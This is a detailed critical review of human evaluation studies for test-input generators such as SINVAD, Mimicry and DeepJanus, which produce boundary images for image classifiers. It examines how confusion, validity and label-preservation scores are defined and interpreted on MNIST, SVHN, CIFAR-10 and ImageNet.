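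Pooling can also hide errors. The network might label the five unanimous 4s as 9s and the five unanimous 9s as 4s. It would then be wrong on all ten images, although its totals of five 4s and five 9s would match the human totals.

Weißl and colleagues published their human results for Mimicry as averages for each tool and dataset. When the source and target classes receive similar shares of the answers on average, readers can't tell whether the images are ambiguous or whether some clearly show one class and the rest clearly show the other.

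A cut-off applied to each image can also discard the ambiguous images that a study of ambiguity needs. When Tramèr and colleagues tried to change as few pixels as possible, 55 of 100 images met their standard of 70% agreement on a new class. The other 45 could include both digits that kept their class and digits that divided the labellers, and a count of successes and failures doesn't separate the two. The cut-off suits their purpose, since they wanted clear cases in which the right label had changed.

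### One person seeing two digits, or two people disagreeing

Even for a single image, a 50–50 split between 4 and 9 can have two causes. Every evaluator may see both digits and pick one more or less at random, or half may clearly see a 4 and the other half a 9. A forced choice gives the same totals in both cases.

A group of evaluators can be divided even when each person in it is confident. Suppose half of them have choice curves with μ = 0.35, the other half have μ = 0.65, and all of them switch sharply, with s = 0.02. At λ = 0.50, the people with the lower μ almost always answer 9 and those with the higher μ almost never do, so the group splits evenly although hardly anyone hesitates. For the same reason, a gradual curve for a whole group doesn't mean that any one person switches gradually.

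A questionnaire can ask directly whether a person sees two classes in one image. Kang and colleagues asked whether an image looks like a particular pair of classes, and Weißl and colleagues let people select every class they recognised. The scoring can still lose this information. Weißl and colleagues add the share of answers for the source class to the share for the target class and call the total boundary preservation. This total is 1 whether every evaluator ticks exactly one of the two classes or half tick both and half tick neither.

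Wei and colleagues have good evidence that some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. They trained a network on the answers of all 246 participants, then tuned a copy for each participant. On data not used in training, the tuned copies predicted their own participant's answers about five percentage points better than the group network did. Tuning helped for 241 of the 246 participants, and the gain was largest on images with high response entropy. If people had been picking at random between two digits they saw equally well, the tuned copies would have had no personal pattern to learn. The pattern could come from what people see or from how they prefer to answer, such as a habit of choosing 9 when in doubt.

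In a follow-up with 18 new participants, Wei and colleagues used the tuned networks to make images meant to look like one digit to one person and another digit to their partner. When partners split between the intended digits, they split in the planned direction about 12 percentage points more often than on the earlier images. The share of images on which partners split at all rose by only three points. These effects are small, but random guessing wouldn't produce them.

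*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies a similar approach to facial expressions, with 66 participants. It proposes that each person has their own boundaries between emotions. If so, no single classifier's boundaries can match everyone's.

When scoring the classifier, it may not matter much whether people firmly disagree about an image or each see both digits, because the image has no agreed label in either case. But if they firmly disagree, a report that the image "looks like both a 4 and a 9" would be false for nearly every person who saw it.

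### What class labels leave out

If people answer 4 for both images in the pair, the network's 9 is an error, but class labels don't show what kind of error. People still see a 9 in DLFuzz's noisy 9 and a 5 in the redrawn DeepJanus 5s that a weak classifier got wrong, so a table of answers would show the same result for both.

The difference matters to whoever has to fix the classifier, because pixel noise is mainly a security problem, whereas a realistic 5 that the network misreads is one a customer might write.

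Evaluators' class answers can test whether an altered image keeps its original label, but they don't show how much the image has changed or whether it looks natural.

One remedy is to ask about realism as well as whether the original class is present. Weissl and colleagues had people rate each image's realism from 1 to 5, reasoning that an object may still be recognisable in a cartoon-like picture that isn't a fair test of the classifier. Low ratings can identify visibly corrupted images, but not classic adversarial images, whose noise is too faint to see and which look as realistic as the original photographs.

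To detect faint noise, evaluators have to compare the altered image with the original. If the network labels the original correctly but mislabels a copy that people can't tell apart from it, the network has responded to a change they can't see. If people see a natural-looking 4 that clearly differs from the original, an ordinary error is the better explanation.

A measured distance between pixels can support this comparison by human evaluators but can't replace it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of exactly the same Euclidean size as that change to the original photograph. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. They also prove that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

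### Ambiguity is not an error

When people divide over an image that the network scores almost equally for two labels, their disagreement is evidence that the boundary between those labels is meaningful there. It isn't evidence of an error, because a good share of people would accept either label. If 55% of evaluators answer "4", 40% answer "9" and 5% answer "7", a network that outputs 4 matches 55% of the answers, more than it would with any other label.

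Weiss and colleagues built a generator, AmbiGuess, to make ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, it trains an autoencoder on only those classes, with a gap between them in the latent space, and generates images from the gap. Each image gets a probability for both classes instead of a single label. Classifiers trained partly on ambiguous digits made this way chose the more probable class for only 53% of new ones, but that class was among their top two 98% of the time. The 53% figure is low mostly because the two classes were so close that even an ideal classifier would often miss.

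The same experiment suggests that ambiguous images don't always lie on an ordinary classifier's boundary. Classifiers trained only on normal MNIST digits ranked the two intended classes highest for just 32% of the AmbiGuess images. A network, not evaluators, produced the class probabilities, so some of the images may not look ambiguous to people. But if most do, a search along an ordinary classifier's boundary will miss many ambiguous digits.

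A network can still make an error on an ambiguous image. If people are divided between 4 and 9, the label 7 is wrong, and extreme confidence in either 4 or 9 would be misleading. Weiss and colleagues give the example of an ultrasound image that contains too little information to show whether a patient has cancer. A reliable probability would help the patient decide about further tests, unlike a confident yes or no. Boundary searches are unlikely to find this overconfidence, because they select images for which the network gives different labels nearly equal probabilities.

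Whether ambiguity counts for or against a generator depends on its purpose. Kang and colleagues wanted to show that their search stays among realistic images, so they treat human confusion as a success, and an answer of either class raises Mimicry's boundary preservation score. Weissl and colleagues were looking for images with a clear right answer that the network gets wrong, so they count "Unsure" answers against their generator, HyNeA. Both choices make sense, but an image that looks like both a 4 and a 9 could improve one score and worsen the other.

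Definitions of validity differ in a similar way. Riccio and Tonella require a confident label, which excludes truly ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues, including Tonella, count such images as valid. They call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero, and invalid if no class does.

The second definition suits boundary testing better, but taken literally it is very permissive. A 4 would be ambiguous if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a 9. For their test set, Weiss and colleagues kept only images whose two class probabilities differed by at most 0.25. The same limit applied to human answers would include a 55% to 40% split and exclude a 95% to 5% split.

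The questionnaire that Riccio and Tonella used is looser than their definition. For digits, assessors chose one of the ten classes or said that the image wasn't a digit, without rating their confidence. Someone hesitating between a 5 and a 6 would pick one, and that answer would count towards validity. Riccio and Tonella gave each image to two assessors and based label preservation on the images where the two did not disagree. If an image divides people evenly between 5 and 6, two assessors will choose the same digit half the time, and the image will then count as a clear 5 or a clear 6.

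## The SINVAD study: do boundary images look like two classes?

In their 2024 study of SINVAD, Kang and colleagues avoided the forced choice by asking people to rate separately how much each image resembled each of two classes. A person who saw both digits could give both a high rating. The researchers collected 18,000 evaluations of 800 images from more than 500 people.

The SINVAD study used human confusion to test the search space indirectly, instead of asking people how realistic each image looked. If a search among realistic images can cross a class boundary only by changing the digit itself, then boundary images that confuse people suggest that SINVAD's latent space resembles the space of realistic images.

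### Two ratings for every image

The study used the MNIST digits and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters in the same format. Kang and colleagues chose them because it is much easier to imagine a confusing digit or letter than something that could be either a sneaker or a T-shirt. The choice is reasonable, but it restricts the test to classes that can plausibly have something in between.

For each dataset they took 100 test images and made three altered versions of each. Suppose the starting image is a 7. SINVAD searches for a nearby boundary image, and if the classifier's top two classes for the result are 7 and 9, then 9 becomes the target class. Two pixel attacks then start from the same 7 and look for the boundary between the same two classes. This gives four versions of the image:

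- The unaltered 7 from the dataset.
- A version from Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest pixel change that alters the label. It is normally still the same 7, with faint marks.
- A version from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's error. It is the same 7 under a more visible layer of noise.
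- SINVAD's version, which the decoder draws afresh, with the strokes bent towards a 9.

Kang and colleagues recruited about 300 people per dataset through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw 33 randomly assigned images, ten from each of the three generation methods and three unaltered ones to check that they understood the task. Each generated image received about 30 evaluations, and each unaltered image about ten. The article gives no rule for excluding people who failed the check.

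Evaluators rated, from 1 to 5, how much the image resembled the source class and how much it resembled the target class. The main measure is the confusion score:

confusion = 5 − |target rating − source rating|.

If someone rates the 7 at 5 and the 9 at 1, the confusion score is 1, the lowest possible. If they rate both at 3, the score is 5, the highest.

The subtraction happens within each person's answer, so the score can distinguish disagreement between people from ambiguity that each person sees. The average is 1 if half the evaluators are sure they see a 7 and the other half are sure they see a 9, but 5 if everyone sees both digits equally.

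The weakness is that an image resembling neither class also gets a score of 5, because the evaluator rates both classes at 1. Static would get this score, and so would a clear 4 if the question were about 0 and 7. Such a 4 could arise because, as Weiss and colleagues found in the latent space of a standard variational autoencoder, a straight path from the 0s to the 7s ran through the 4s. SINVAD should usually avoid the problem, because the classifier would label that image 4 and so make 4 the target class. But if the classifier failed to recognize the 4, the image would count as extremely confusing.

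To guard against meaningless images, Kang and colleagues also added the two ratings and called the sum the image's acceptability. It ranges from 2 to 10, and an image of static should score 2.

### How people answered

SINVAD's images had the highest confusion scores on both datasets, followed by FGSM's. The difference between the two was statistically significant for digits and for letters (p < 0.001, Welch's test). Kang and colleagues describe its size as small to medium, with a Cliff's delta of 0.259 for digits and 0.297 for letters. This means that in random pairs of one SINVAD score and one FGSM score, the SINVAD score would be higher about 63% of the time for digits and 65% for letters, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the methods did not differ.

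The study also compared the four versions made from each starting image. SINVAD's version was the most confusing 55% of the time for digits and 58% for letters, where chance would give 25%. The difference was significant at the 5% level in more than half the cases, far more often than chance would produce.

In over 40% of cases, though, another version confused people more. Sometimes it was the unaltered image, because some of the original handwriting was hard to identify, especially among the letters. Sample size may also have contributed, since an average of ten answers varies more than an average of 30, so an unaltered image could more easily rank as the most confusing by chance.

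A method might raise the confusion score while people still rated the source class clearly above the target class. Kang and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the target rating from the source rating, and found that people favoured the source class less for SINVAD's images than for the attack images. An average difference of zero could also come from two groups who confidently chose different classes, but then the confusion scores would be low.

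The other two measures came out as follows:

| Dataset and measure | Unaltered | C&W | FGSM | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average sum of the two ratings | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.12 |
| Letters: average sum of the two ratings | 6.44 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.55 |
| Digits: seconds per image | 6.13 | 6.69 | 6.90 | 7.20 |
| Letters: seconds per image | 6.64 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.35 |

The sums for SINVAD's images did not differ significantly from those for unaltered images on either dataset. Kang and colleagues conclude that SINVAD makes meaningful images that are more confusing than the attack images. The sums are good evidence that SINVAD's images are not static. If only about 3% of the answers for SINVAD's digits had been a pair of 1s, and the rest had averaged 6.24 like the unaltered digits, the average would have fallen to 6.12.

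However, a sum near 6 is weak evidence that an image is a good example of any class. A clear 7 gets 5 + 1 = 6, but so does an indistinct figure that people rate 3 for both classes. A figure that looked fully like both a 7 and a 9 would get 10. Since SINVAD's sums stayed close to those of unaltered images, any gain in resemblance to the target class must have come with a similar loss of resemblance to the source class. People apparently saw the images as partway between two classes, and seldom as convincing examples of both.

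The sum also doesn't show whether evaluators answered carelessly. Someone clicking at random would average 6 for acceptability and 3.4 for confusion. But every evaluator rated images from all the methods, so random clicking should make the methods look more alike and is unlikely to explain SINVAD's lead.

### What slow answers mean

Kang and colleagues treat response time as indirect evidence of confusion, assuming that people take longer to respond to a confusing image. On both datasets, people responded fastest to unaltered images, then to C&W images, then FGSM, and slowest to SINVAD.

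The gap between SINVAD and FGSM was small, though. For digits it was 0.30 seconds, statistically significant (p < 0.05) but with an effect size of only 0.045. For letters it was 0.16 seconds and not significant, with an effect size of 0.036. Kang and colleagues suggest that the letters were more ambiguous to begin with, which would shrink the differences between methods.

If the effect size is again Cliff's delta, 0.045 means the SINVAD image took longer in about 52% of random pairs. An effect that small can reach significance only with thousands of answers. Each image received roughly 30 answers, so the answers weren't independent, and a test that assumes they were will overstate the evidence.

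Most of the delay also appeared with FGSM images. People took 1.07 seconds longer on SINVAD's digits than on unaltered digits, and 0.77 seconds longer on FGSM's, which is 72% of the SINVAD delay. For letters, the figure was 77%. If FGSM mostly produces recognisable characters with noise on top, much of the extra time may have nothing to do with seeing two classes.

Psychologists have long known that poor image quality slows people down even when they can still tell what they are seeing. In *Two operations in character recognition*, Sternberg reported a 1960s experiment in which twelve students memorised one, two or four digits. They then saw a digit flash up and pulled one of two levers to show whether it was in the set. A checkerboard pattern over the digits slowed their answers by about 85 milliseconds in one session and 70 in another, but only 2–3% of all answers were wrong.

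Sternberg also considered whether the pattern sometimes made one digit look like two different digits. This could have explained part of the delay, but it should also have made people say "yes" to digits outside the memorised set. With four digits in memory, the twelve students should have made this mistake on 9.5% of the relevant trials in the first session. They made it on 2.3%, so Sternberg rejected the explanation.

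Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) found similar delays with MNIST digits in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*. They showed 60 people digits under two levels of noise, and all 60 were slower with the heavier noise. The participants also made more mistakes, so the noise may have made some of the digits ambiguous.

For *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition*, Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky (2024) had 146 people press a key as soon as they recognised a corrupted digit and then enter what it was. People took longer on harder images even when they answered correctly. The average time for correct answers rose from 985 milliseconds for the easiest group of images to 1,265 for the hardest.

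Noise can also make a digit ambiguous. Ahn and colleagues' recognition model sometimes mistook a 4 for a 9 because it joined specks of noise into a line. When 184 people compared this model's errors with a standard network's, they generally found this model's errors more humanlike. Some FGSM images might therefore slow people down because the noise makes one digit look like another. Response time alone can't distinguish this from the effort of seeing through the noise.

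Response times also depend on the task. Rafiei and colleagues found that people took longer when told to concentrate on accuracy instead of speed. In the SINVAD study, people took six or seven seconds per image to look at the picture and choose two ratings. A person might recognise a slightly odd 7 immediately and then spend time deciding whether to rate its resemblance to a 9 as a 1 or a 2.

### Could blur or the question itself explain the ratings?

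The four versions of an image share a starting point, a resolution of 28 × 28 pixels and a question about the same two classes. Low resolution alone therefore can't explain why people rated SINVAD's version as more confusing than FGSM's. A general tendency to see a 9 once someone mentions a 9 can't explain it either, since that should affect all four versions.

Blur is harder to dismiss, because only SINVAD's images pass through an autoencoder, which tends to soften fine detail. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect image quality to affect the ratings. They studied 60 people identifying noisy MNIST digits. When the noise was heavier, average confidence fell from 3.50 to 3.14 on a four-point scale, and even for correct answers it fell from 3.66 to 3.39. Of the seven models of confidence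 they compared, the one that used the difference in evidence between the two most likely digits fit best.

If that is how people judge their confidence, degrading an image narrows the gap between the best answer and the runner-up. The confusion score measures much the same gap, but with ratings of resemblance instead of confidence. Suppose a slightly blurred 7 gets a 4 for "7" and a 2 for "9", while the sharp original got a 5 and a 1. The blur raises the confusion score from 1 to 3 but leaves acceptability at 6, so the check that Kang and colleagues used against static would miss the blur.

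The most useful missing control is an image passed through the autoencoder without any search. If people found these plain reconstructions nearly as confusing as SINVAD's boundary images, the decoder would be the main cause of the confusion. Kang and colleagues did test a classifier on reconstructions. For simple datasets such as MNIST, its accuracy varied by no more than 10% as long as the latent space had at least ten dimensions, and the digit autoencoder in the human study had 400. So reconstruction alone probably didn't turn many 7s into 9s. But a classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether people notice the softer lines and become less sure.

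Blur alone would also not easily explain why the ratings became more balanced between the two classes. A blurred 7 should look less like a 7, but there is no obvious reason for it to look more like a 9. But unsure evaluators may choose the middle of both scales, which would also balance the ratings. A rating for an unrelated digit would help settle this. If people gave an image a 3 for "7", a 3 for "9" and a 1 for "2", the resemblance to a 9 would be specific, whereas a 3 for "2" as well would mean the image was just vague.

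Evaluators in the SINVAD study always knew which two classes to look for. Naming the classes could also affect answers more for an indistinct image than for a clear one, since a hint is unlikely to change how someone reads a sharp 7. Weiss and colleagues describe an indistinct image from their own generator, AmbiGuess, that was meant to lie between a 1 and a 4. Someone who knows to look for both digits can find them, but neither is clearly visible, and Weiss and colleagues thought some people might consider the image invalid.

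The choice of classes also favours SINVAD. Its search could cross into whichever class was closest in the latent space, while the pixel attacks had to target the class SINVAD had found. An attack might have reached a different class more easily, but nobody asked people about that class. A fairer comparison would include some class pairs from attacks that were free to reach any class.

### From confusing images to a realistic search space

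Kang and colleagues conclude that SINVAD's search space is closer to human perception than the pixel space. They reason that a search through realistic images would produce confusing boundary images. Even if that is true, confusing images can also come from an unrealistic space. For example, a double exposure of a 7 and a 9 would resemble both digits, but a person wouldn't write one.

Weiss and colleagues argue that most pairs of FashionMNIST clothing classes can't be ambiguous in reality. They therefore judged AmbiGuess by whether people would disagree about which class its clothing images belonged to, even if no such object could exist. Most of the images they reviewed looked like one item laid over another. Such an image can seem to belong to both classes and still be completely unrealistic.

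The comparison methods also make the test easier for SINVAD to pass. Pixel attacks barely change how a picture looks, so a generator that redraws the strokes should produce more confusing images almost regardless of how realistic its drawings are. The ratings do support the narrower conclusion that, near the boundary, SINVAD's images are more likely than C&W's or FGSM's to look partly like the other class. That is useful to know about a test generator, and blur is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

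A good search space should also include the unusual images that a classifier will receive in practice. People rate only the images the autoencoder generates, so their ratings can't reveal kinds of handwriting it never learned to produce. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on a collection with few faces of a certain ethnicity will rarely produce such faces, which makes it a poor tool for finding unfair treatment of that group.

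Weiss and colleagues list SINVAD among the generators whose boundary images may include invalid images and even clear ones. SINVAD's modest lead in the human ratings could come from such a mixture, since the ratings are averaged over all its images.

Kang and colleagues list evaluators' mistakes and differences in perception as threats to their results, and they recruited about 300 people per dataset to reduce the effect of both. Recruiting more people reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of a bias that nearly everyone shares. Such a bias could affect how people respond to blur or to the named classes.

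They also concede that raw pixels may not be the best alternative to compare with a latent space, although they suspect that any representation able to capture an image's overall structure would resemble a latent space. They tested only a few network architectures, on datasets that untrained people can judge. The same questionnaire would be much harder to use on ImageNet, where an evaluator may not know what either of the two named classes looks like.

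## Human verdicts on later test generators

Studies of other test generators have mostly used simpler questions than the SINVAD study's two rating scales. In some, participants can name the class they see or reject the image, while in others they answer only about the source class. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues recruited 364 people, the most of the five studies compared here, for *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), which they presented in 2025 at ICST, a software testing conference.

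| Study | Images judged | People per image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | 100 per generator for MNIST and SVHN, 20 for ImageNet | 2 | Which class is this, if any? |
| Maryam and colleagues | 4 to 99 per model, task and step size | 2 | Which class is this, if any? |
| Weißl and colleagues (Mimicry) | 10 per generator and dataset | About 20 | Which of these classes do you recognise? |
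| *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* | 25 per setting | 2, who settled their disagreements | Is this a valid example of the source class? |
| Weissl and colleagues (HyNeA) | 20 each for HyNeA and Mimicry, 4 for GIFTbench | 9 or 11 | Is the source class present, and how realistic is the image? |

The teams overlap. Every one of the five papers has Vincenzo Riccio or Andrea Stocco among its authors, and three have both.

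### Five generators, two assessors per image

Riccio and Tonella gave every generator the same source class for each dataset (the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, pizza for ImageNet) and collected images that the classifier no longer assigned to that class. They divided the images among 110 surveys and had two people answer each survey. Every survey mixed images from all the generators and included one image with an obvious answer to catch careless participants.

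Assessors couldn't choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they chose from four options: the source class, the class the network had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

Riccio and Tonella dropped any image in which one assessor saw a class and the other saw none. Validity is the share of the remaining images in which both assessors saw a class, and label preservation is the share of valid images that still showed the source class. Feature Perturbations, the only generator new to this report, alters the output of the first layers of a generative adversarial network.

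| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label preserved | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label preserved | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

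On MNIST, people recognised a digit in nearly all the images from the two latent-space generators, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, but over 40% of those images no longer showed a 5. The network was right not to call these images a 5, but it may still have misclassified some of them, for instance by answering 3 where people saw a 6. The published percentages don't show how often the network's answer matched the digit people saw.

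SINVAD's result on SVHN is more extreme. The two assessors agreed that 67 of its 100 images showed a digit, but only about six of those still showed a 5. Riccio and Tonella conclude that SINVAD made convincing house numbers but changed the digit.

DLFuzz preserved the label on only 50% of its SVHN images, which needs a different explanation because DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly and preserved the label on 99% of its MNIST images. Its changes may have done more harm on SVHN, but people may also misread many unaltered SVHN images, which are small and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. Riccio and Tonella report no human answers for unaltered SVHN images, so it is unclear how much of the label loss on SVHN comes from the generators.

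Some of the percentages are based on few images. For SINVAD on ImageNet, the assessors agreed about validity on only ten of the 20 images and judged six of those valid, so the 83% label preservation is five images out of six. Riccio and Tonella had replaced SINVAD's autoencoder with a large generative adversarial network for this task, and people rejected some of SINVAD's images as jumbles of unrelated parts. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD pushed the network's internal values outside the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations avoids.

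Excluding images on which the two assessors disagreed also raises the validity scores, especially on SVHN, where they disagreed on about a quarter of the images. If those images counted as invalid, SINVAD's validity there would fall from 90% to 67% and DLFuzz's from 96% to 70%.

### One search, three kinds of generative model

The generators in that study differ in both how they search and how they make images, so it is hard to tell which affects people's answers. Maryam and colleagues fixed the search and changed only the generative model: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model. The search lowers the classifier's confidence in the source class relative to the highest-scoring other class, and stops at the first image that the classifier mislabels. Each model started from 100 latent vectors per task, and the search used only those whose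 images the classifier labelled correctly.

Two assessors judged each image, with much the same options as in the earlier study, except that the ImageNet list included eight classes the classifier often predicted. The scoring was stricter because an image stayed in the total and counted against the model if the assessors disagreed about its validity. The results below are for the larger of two search steps. Each cell gives the number of images the classifier mislabelled, the number both assessors considered valid, and the number of valid images that preserved the label.

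| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Across the table, the generator counted 1,104 images as mislabelled by the classifiers. People confirmed the source class in 363 of them, about a third. Another 324 were valid but didn't preserve the label, and some of these could be the semantically ambiguous images needed for a boundary study. If one person calls an image a 4 and another calls it a 9, they still agree that it is valid, but the published counts don't show how often that happened.

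The diffusion model did far better than the others on CIFAR-10 but worst on MNIST, perhaps because it was trained on colour pictures and had to be adapted to small grey digits. A newer generative model therefore doesn't guarantee more recognisable test images.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation, but the effect seems to depend on the task. With the larger step, the number of label-preserving images from the diffusion model rose from 39 to 46 for teddy bears but fell from 15 to 4 for SVHN, even though the SVHN search produced more mislabelled images.

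### What people saw in Mimicry's images

Weißl and colleagues used fewer images and showed each to more people. They recruited 30 people per dataset and kept about 20 after an attention check. Participants first looked at ordinary images from the dataset to learn the classes. They then saw ten images from each generator and selected every class they recognised, or "Not applicable" if they recognised none.

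Letting people name the source class, the target class, both or something else suits boundary images better than asking only about the source class. Weißl and colleagues report the shares for the source and target classes, their sum (boundary preservation) and validity, which here means that the person recognised any listed class. Subtracting boundary preservation from validity gives the share for unrelated classes, if few people named more than one class.

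| Dataset | Generator | Source class | Target class | Unrelated listed class | No class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 36% | 27% | 16% | 21% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 5% | 17% |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 42% | 28% | 25% | 6% |
| FashionMNIST | SINVAD | 27% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| FashionMNIST | DeepJanus | 27% | 21% | 34% | 18% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 30% | 14% |
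| SVHN | SINVAD | 13% | 23% | 31% | 33% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 38% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 24% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 26% | 12% | 21% | 41% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 46% | 29% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 24% | 6% | 40% | 29% |

Mimicry's MNIST results are what a good boundary generator should produce. The search brings the classifier close to a tie between two digits, and people also named those two digits about equally often, with few seeing anything else. DeepJanus's MNIST images mostly still looked like the source digit, so they are more likely to show plain classifier errors.

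On CIFAR-10, Mimicry brought the classifier about equally close to a tie, but people named the source class five times as often as the target. They were also more likely to name an unrelated class, or none, than the target. If the source is a car and the target a truck, one would expect these answers for an odd or damaged picture of a car with only a hint of a truck.

On ImageNet, 71% of answers named one of the listed classes, but only 19% named the source class and 6% the target class. The largest group, 46%, named one of the other eight. Answering "stingray" for a mixture of a hen and an ostrich raises Mimicry's validity score, even though the answer has nothing to do with the boundary being tested.

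If a generator has mixed visible features of the target into an image, people should name the target more often than they name the average unrelated class. Each of these tests offered ten classes, so eight were unrelated to the pair.

| Mimicry on | Target class | Average unrelated class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | 28% | 3% |
| SVHN | 33% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 6% | 6% |

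The target's lead is very large on MNIST and clear on the other two simple datasets, but it shrinks on CIFAR-10 and nearly disappears on ImageNet. Even a small lead on ImageNet would have been weak evidence, because the target is usually a class that resembles the source. The ten ImageNet classes included three sharks, two rays, a cock and a hen, and some participants may have been unable to tell the sharks apart in ordinary photographs.

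Weißl and colleagues describe Mimicry's boundary images as semantically meaningful. People's answers support that description for MNIST and, to a lesser extent, for FashionMNIST and SVHN. For CIFAR-10, the answers support only the claim that many images still show the source class. For ImageNet, there is almost no sign that people saw the boundary between the two intended classes.

The abstract also describes the images from SINVAD and DeepJanus as mainly corrupted or invalid. "Corrupted" could refer to their appearance, but "mainly invalid" doesn't fit the human answers. People recognised a listed class in SINVAD's images 59–79% of the time and in DeepJanus's 79–83% of the time.

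Weißl and colleagues advertise on the project's web page that Mimicry's validity is up to 36% higher than that of the other generators. That figure matches the relative gain on CIFAR-10, where Mimicry scored 80.3% and SINVAD 58.9%, a difference of 21 percentage points. On ImageNet the difference was 0.4 points.

### How did double answers count?

Participants were told to select every class they recognised, so their answers could have shown whether individual people saw two digits in one image. But Weißl and colleagues don't say how they counted an answer that named both.

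Suppose a person ticks both 5 and 6 for an image meant to lie between them. The answer can count as a full vote for each digit or as half a vote for each. If everyone answered this way, full votes would make the source and target shares 100% each, for a sum of 200%, and half votes would make them 50% each.

Boundary preservation is lower than validity in all 13 rows of the published results. With half votes this has to happen, because the two shares can't add up to more than the share of people who recognised something. With full votes it would suggest that double answers were rare. If a fifth of the MNIST answers for Mimicry had included both digits, only 68% would have included at least one of them. Another 28% would have had to name only some other digit to bring validity up to 96.5%, which is unlikely for images so close to two particular digits.

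The near-even split on MNIST can be read in two ways, depending on how Weißl and colleagues counted answers that named both digits. If such an answer gave each digit a full vote, few people saw both, and the split comes from differences between people or between images. If it gave each digit half a vote, nearly everyone might have seen both. The number of double answers for each image would show which reading is right.

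An SVHN picture of a house number can contain two separate digits. A person who sees a clear 1 beside a clear 5 would correctly tick both, even though neither is ambiguous.

### Why blurred photographs beat Mimicry on ImageNet

Mimicry had the higher boundary preservation on every dataset except ImageNet, where SINVAD scored 31% and Mimicry 25%. The whole difference on ImageNet came from the source class, which people named in 24% of answers for SINVAD and 19% for Mimicry. They named the target class in 6.4% of answers for both generators, so SINVAD's higher score doesn't mean that its images looked more like a mixture of the two classes.

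Weißl and colleagues attribute this to SINVAD's blurred objects being easier to recognise than Mimicry's mixed ones. At 128 × 128 pixels, a blurred picture of an ostrich can still show a long neck and a round body, which may be enough for people to recognise it. The picture then scores well on boundary preservation because it looks like an ostrich, even if nothing about it resembles the target.

Image size probably explains part of the difference from CIFAR-10, where pictures have only 32 × 32 pixels and blur leaves much less detail to recognise. For SINVAD, 41% of answers on CIFAR-10 named no class, compared with 29% on ImageNet. But SINVAD's source share was almost the same on both datasets, at 26% and 24%. Mimicry's fell from 47% to 19%, so the ranking changed more because Mimicry did worse on ImageNet than because SINVAD did better.

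SINVAD's search had little chance of producing a real mixture. It takes smaller steps when it makes no progress and eventually stops, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it stopped after using the minimum possible budget. Many of its ImageNet images had also moved completely outside the source class's boundary, but any answer that named the source class still raised boundary preservation.

The lead is also small. With ten images and about 20 people, each score is based on roughly 200 answers. The two generators differ by about 11 answers, a gap that one unusually recognisable photograph could produce.

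### "Valid" as "still a 4"

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* tests whether truncation, which pulls a generated image towards the generator's average, makes Mimicry-style boundary images more acceptable to people. For each setting, the search ran until it had 25 images whose label had changed. The table shows how many of these the two assessors accepted as valid examples of the source class. Truncation gets stronger from left to right.

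| Dataset | None | ψ = 0.9 | ψ = 0.8 | ψ = 0.7 | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| FashionMNIST | 23 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

On MNIST, acceptance rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 68%. The increase is probably real, since nine more images out of 25 is a lot, but the results fluctuate too much between neighbouring settings to show that 0.6 is the best value.

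The truncation study's 44% is far below the 96.5% MNIST validity in the Mimicry study, mostly because the two studies define "valid" differently. A 4 that had turned into a clear 9 was valid in the Mimicry study because people recognised a digit, but invalid in the truncation study because it was no longer a 4. The Mimicry study's closest equivalent to the 44% is its 46% source share.

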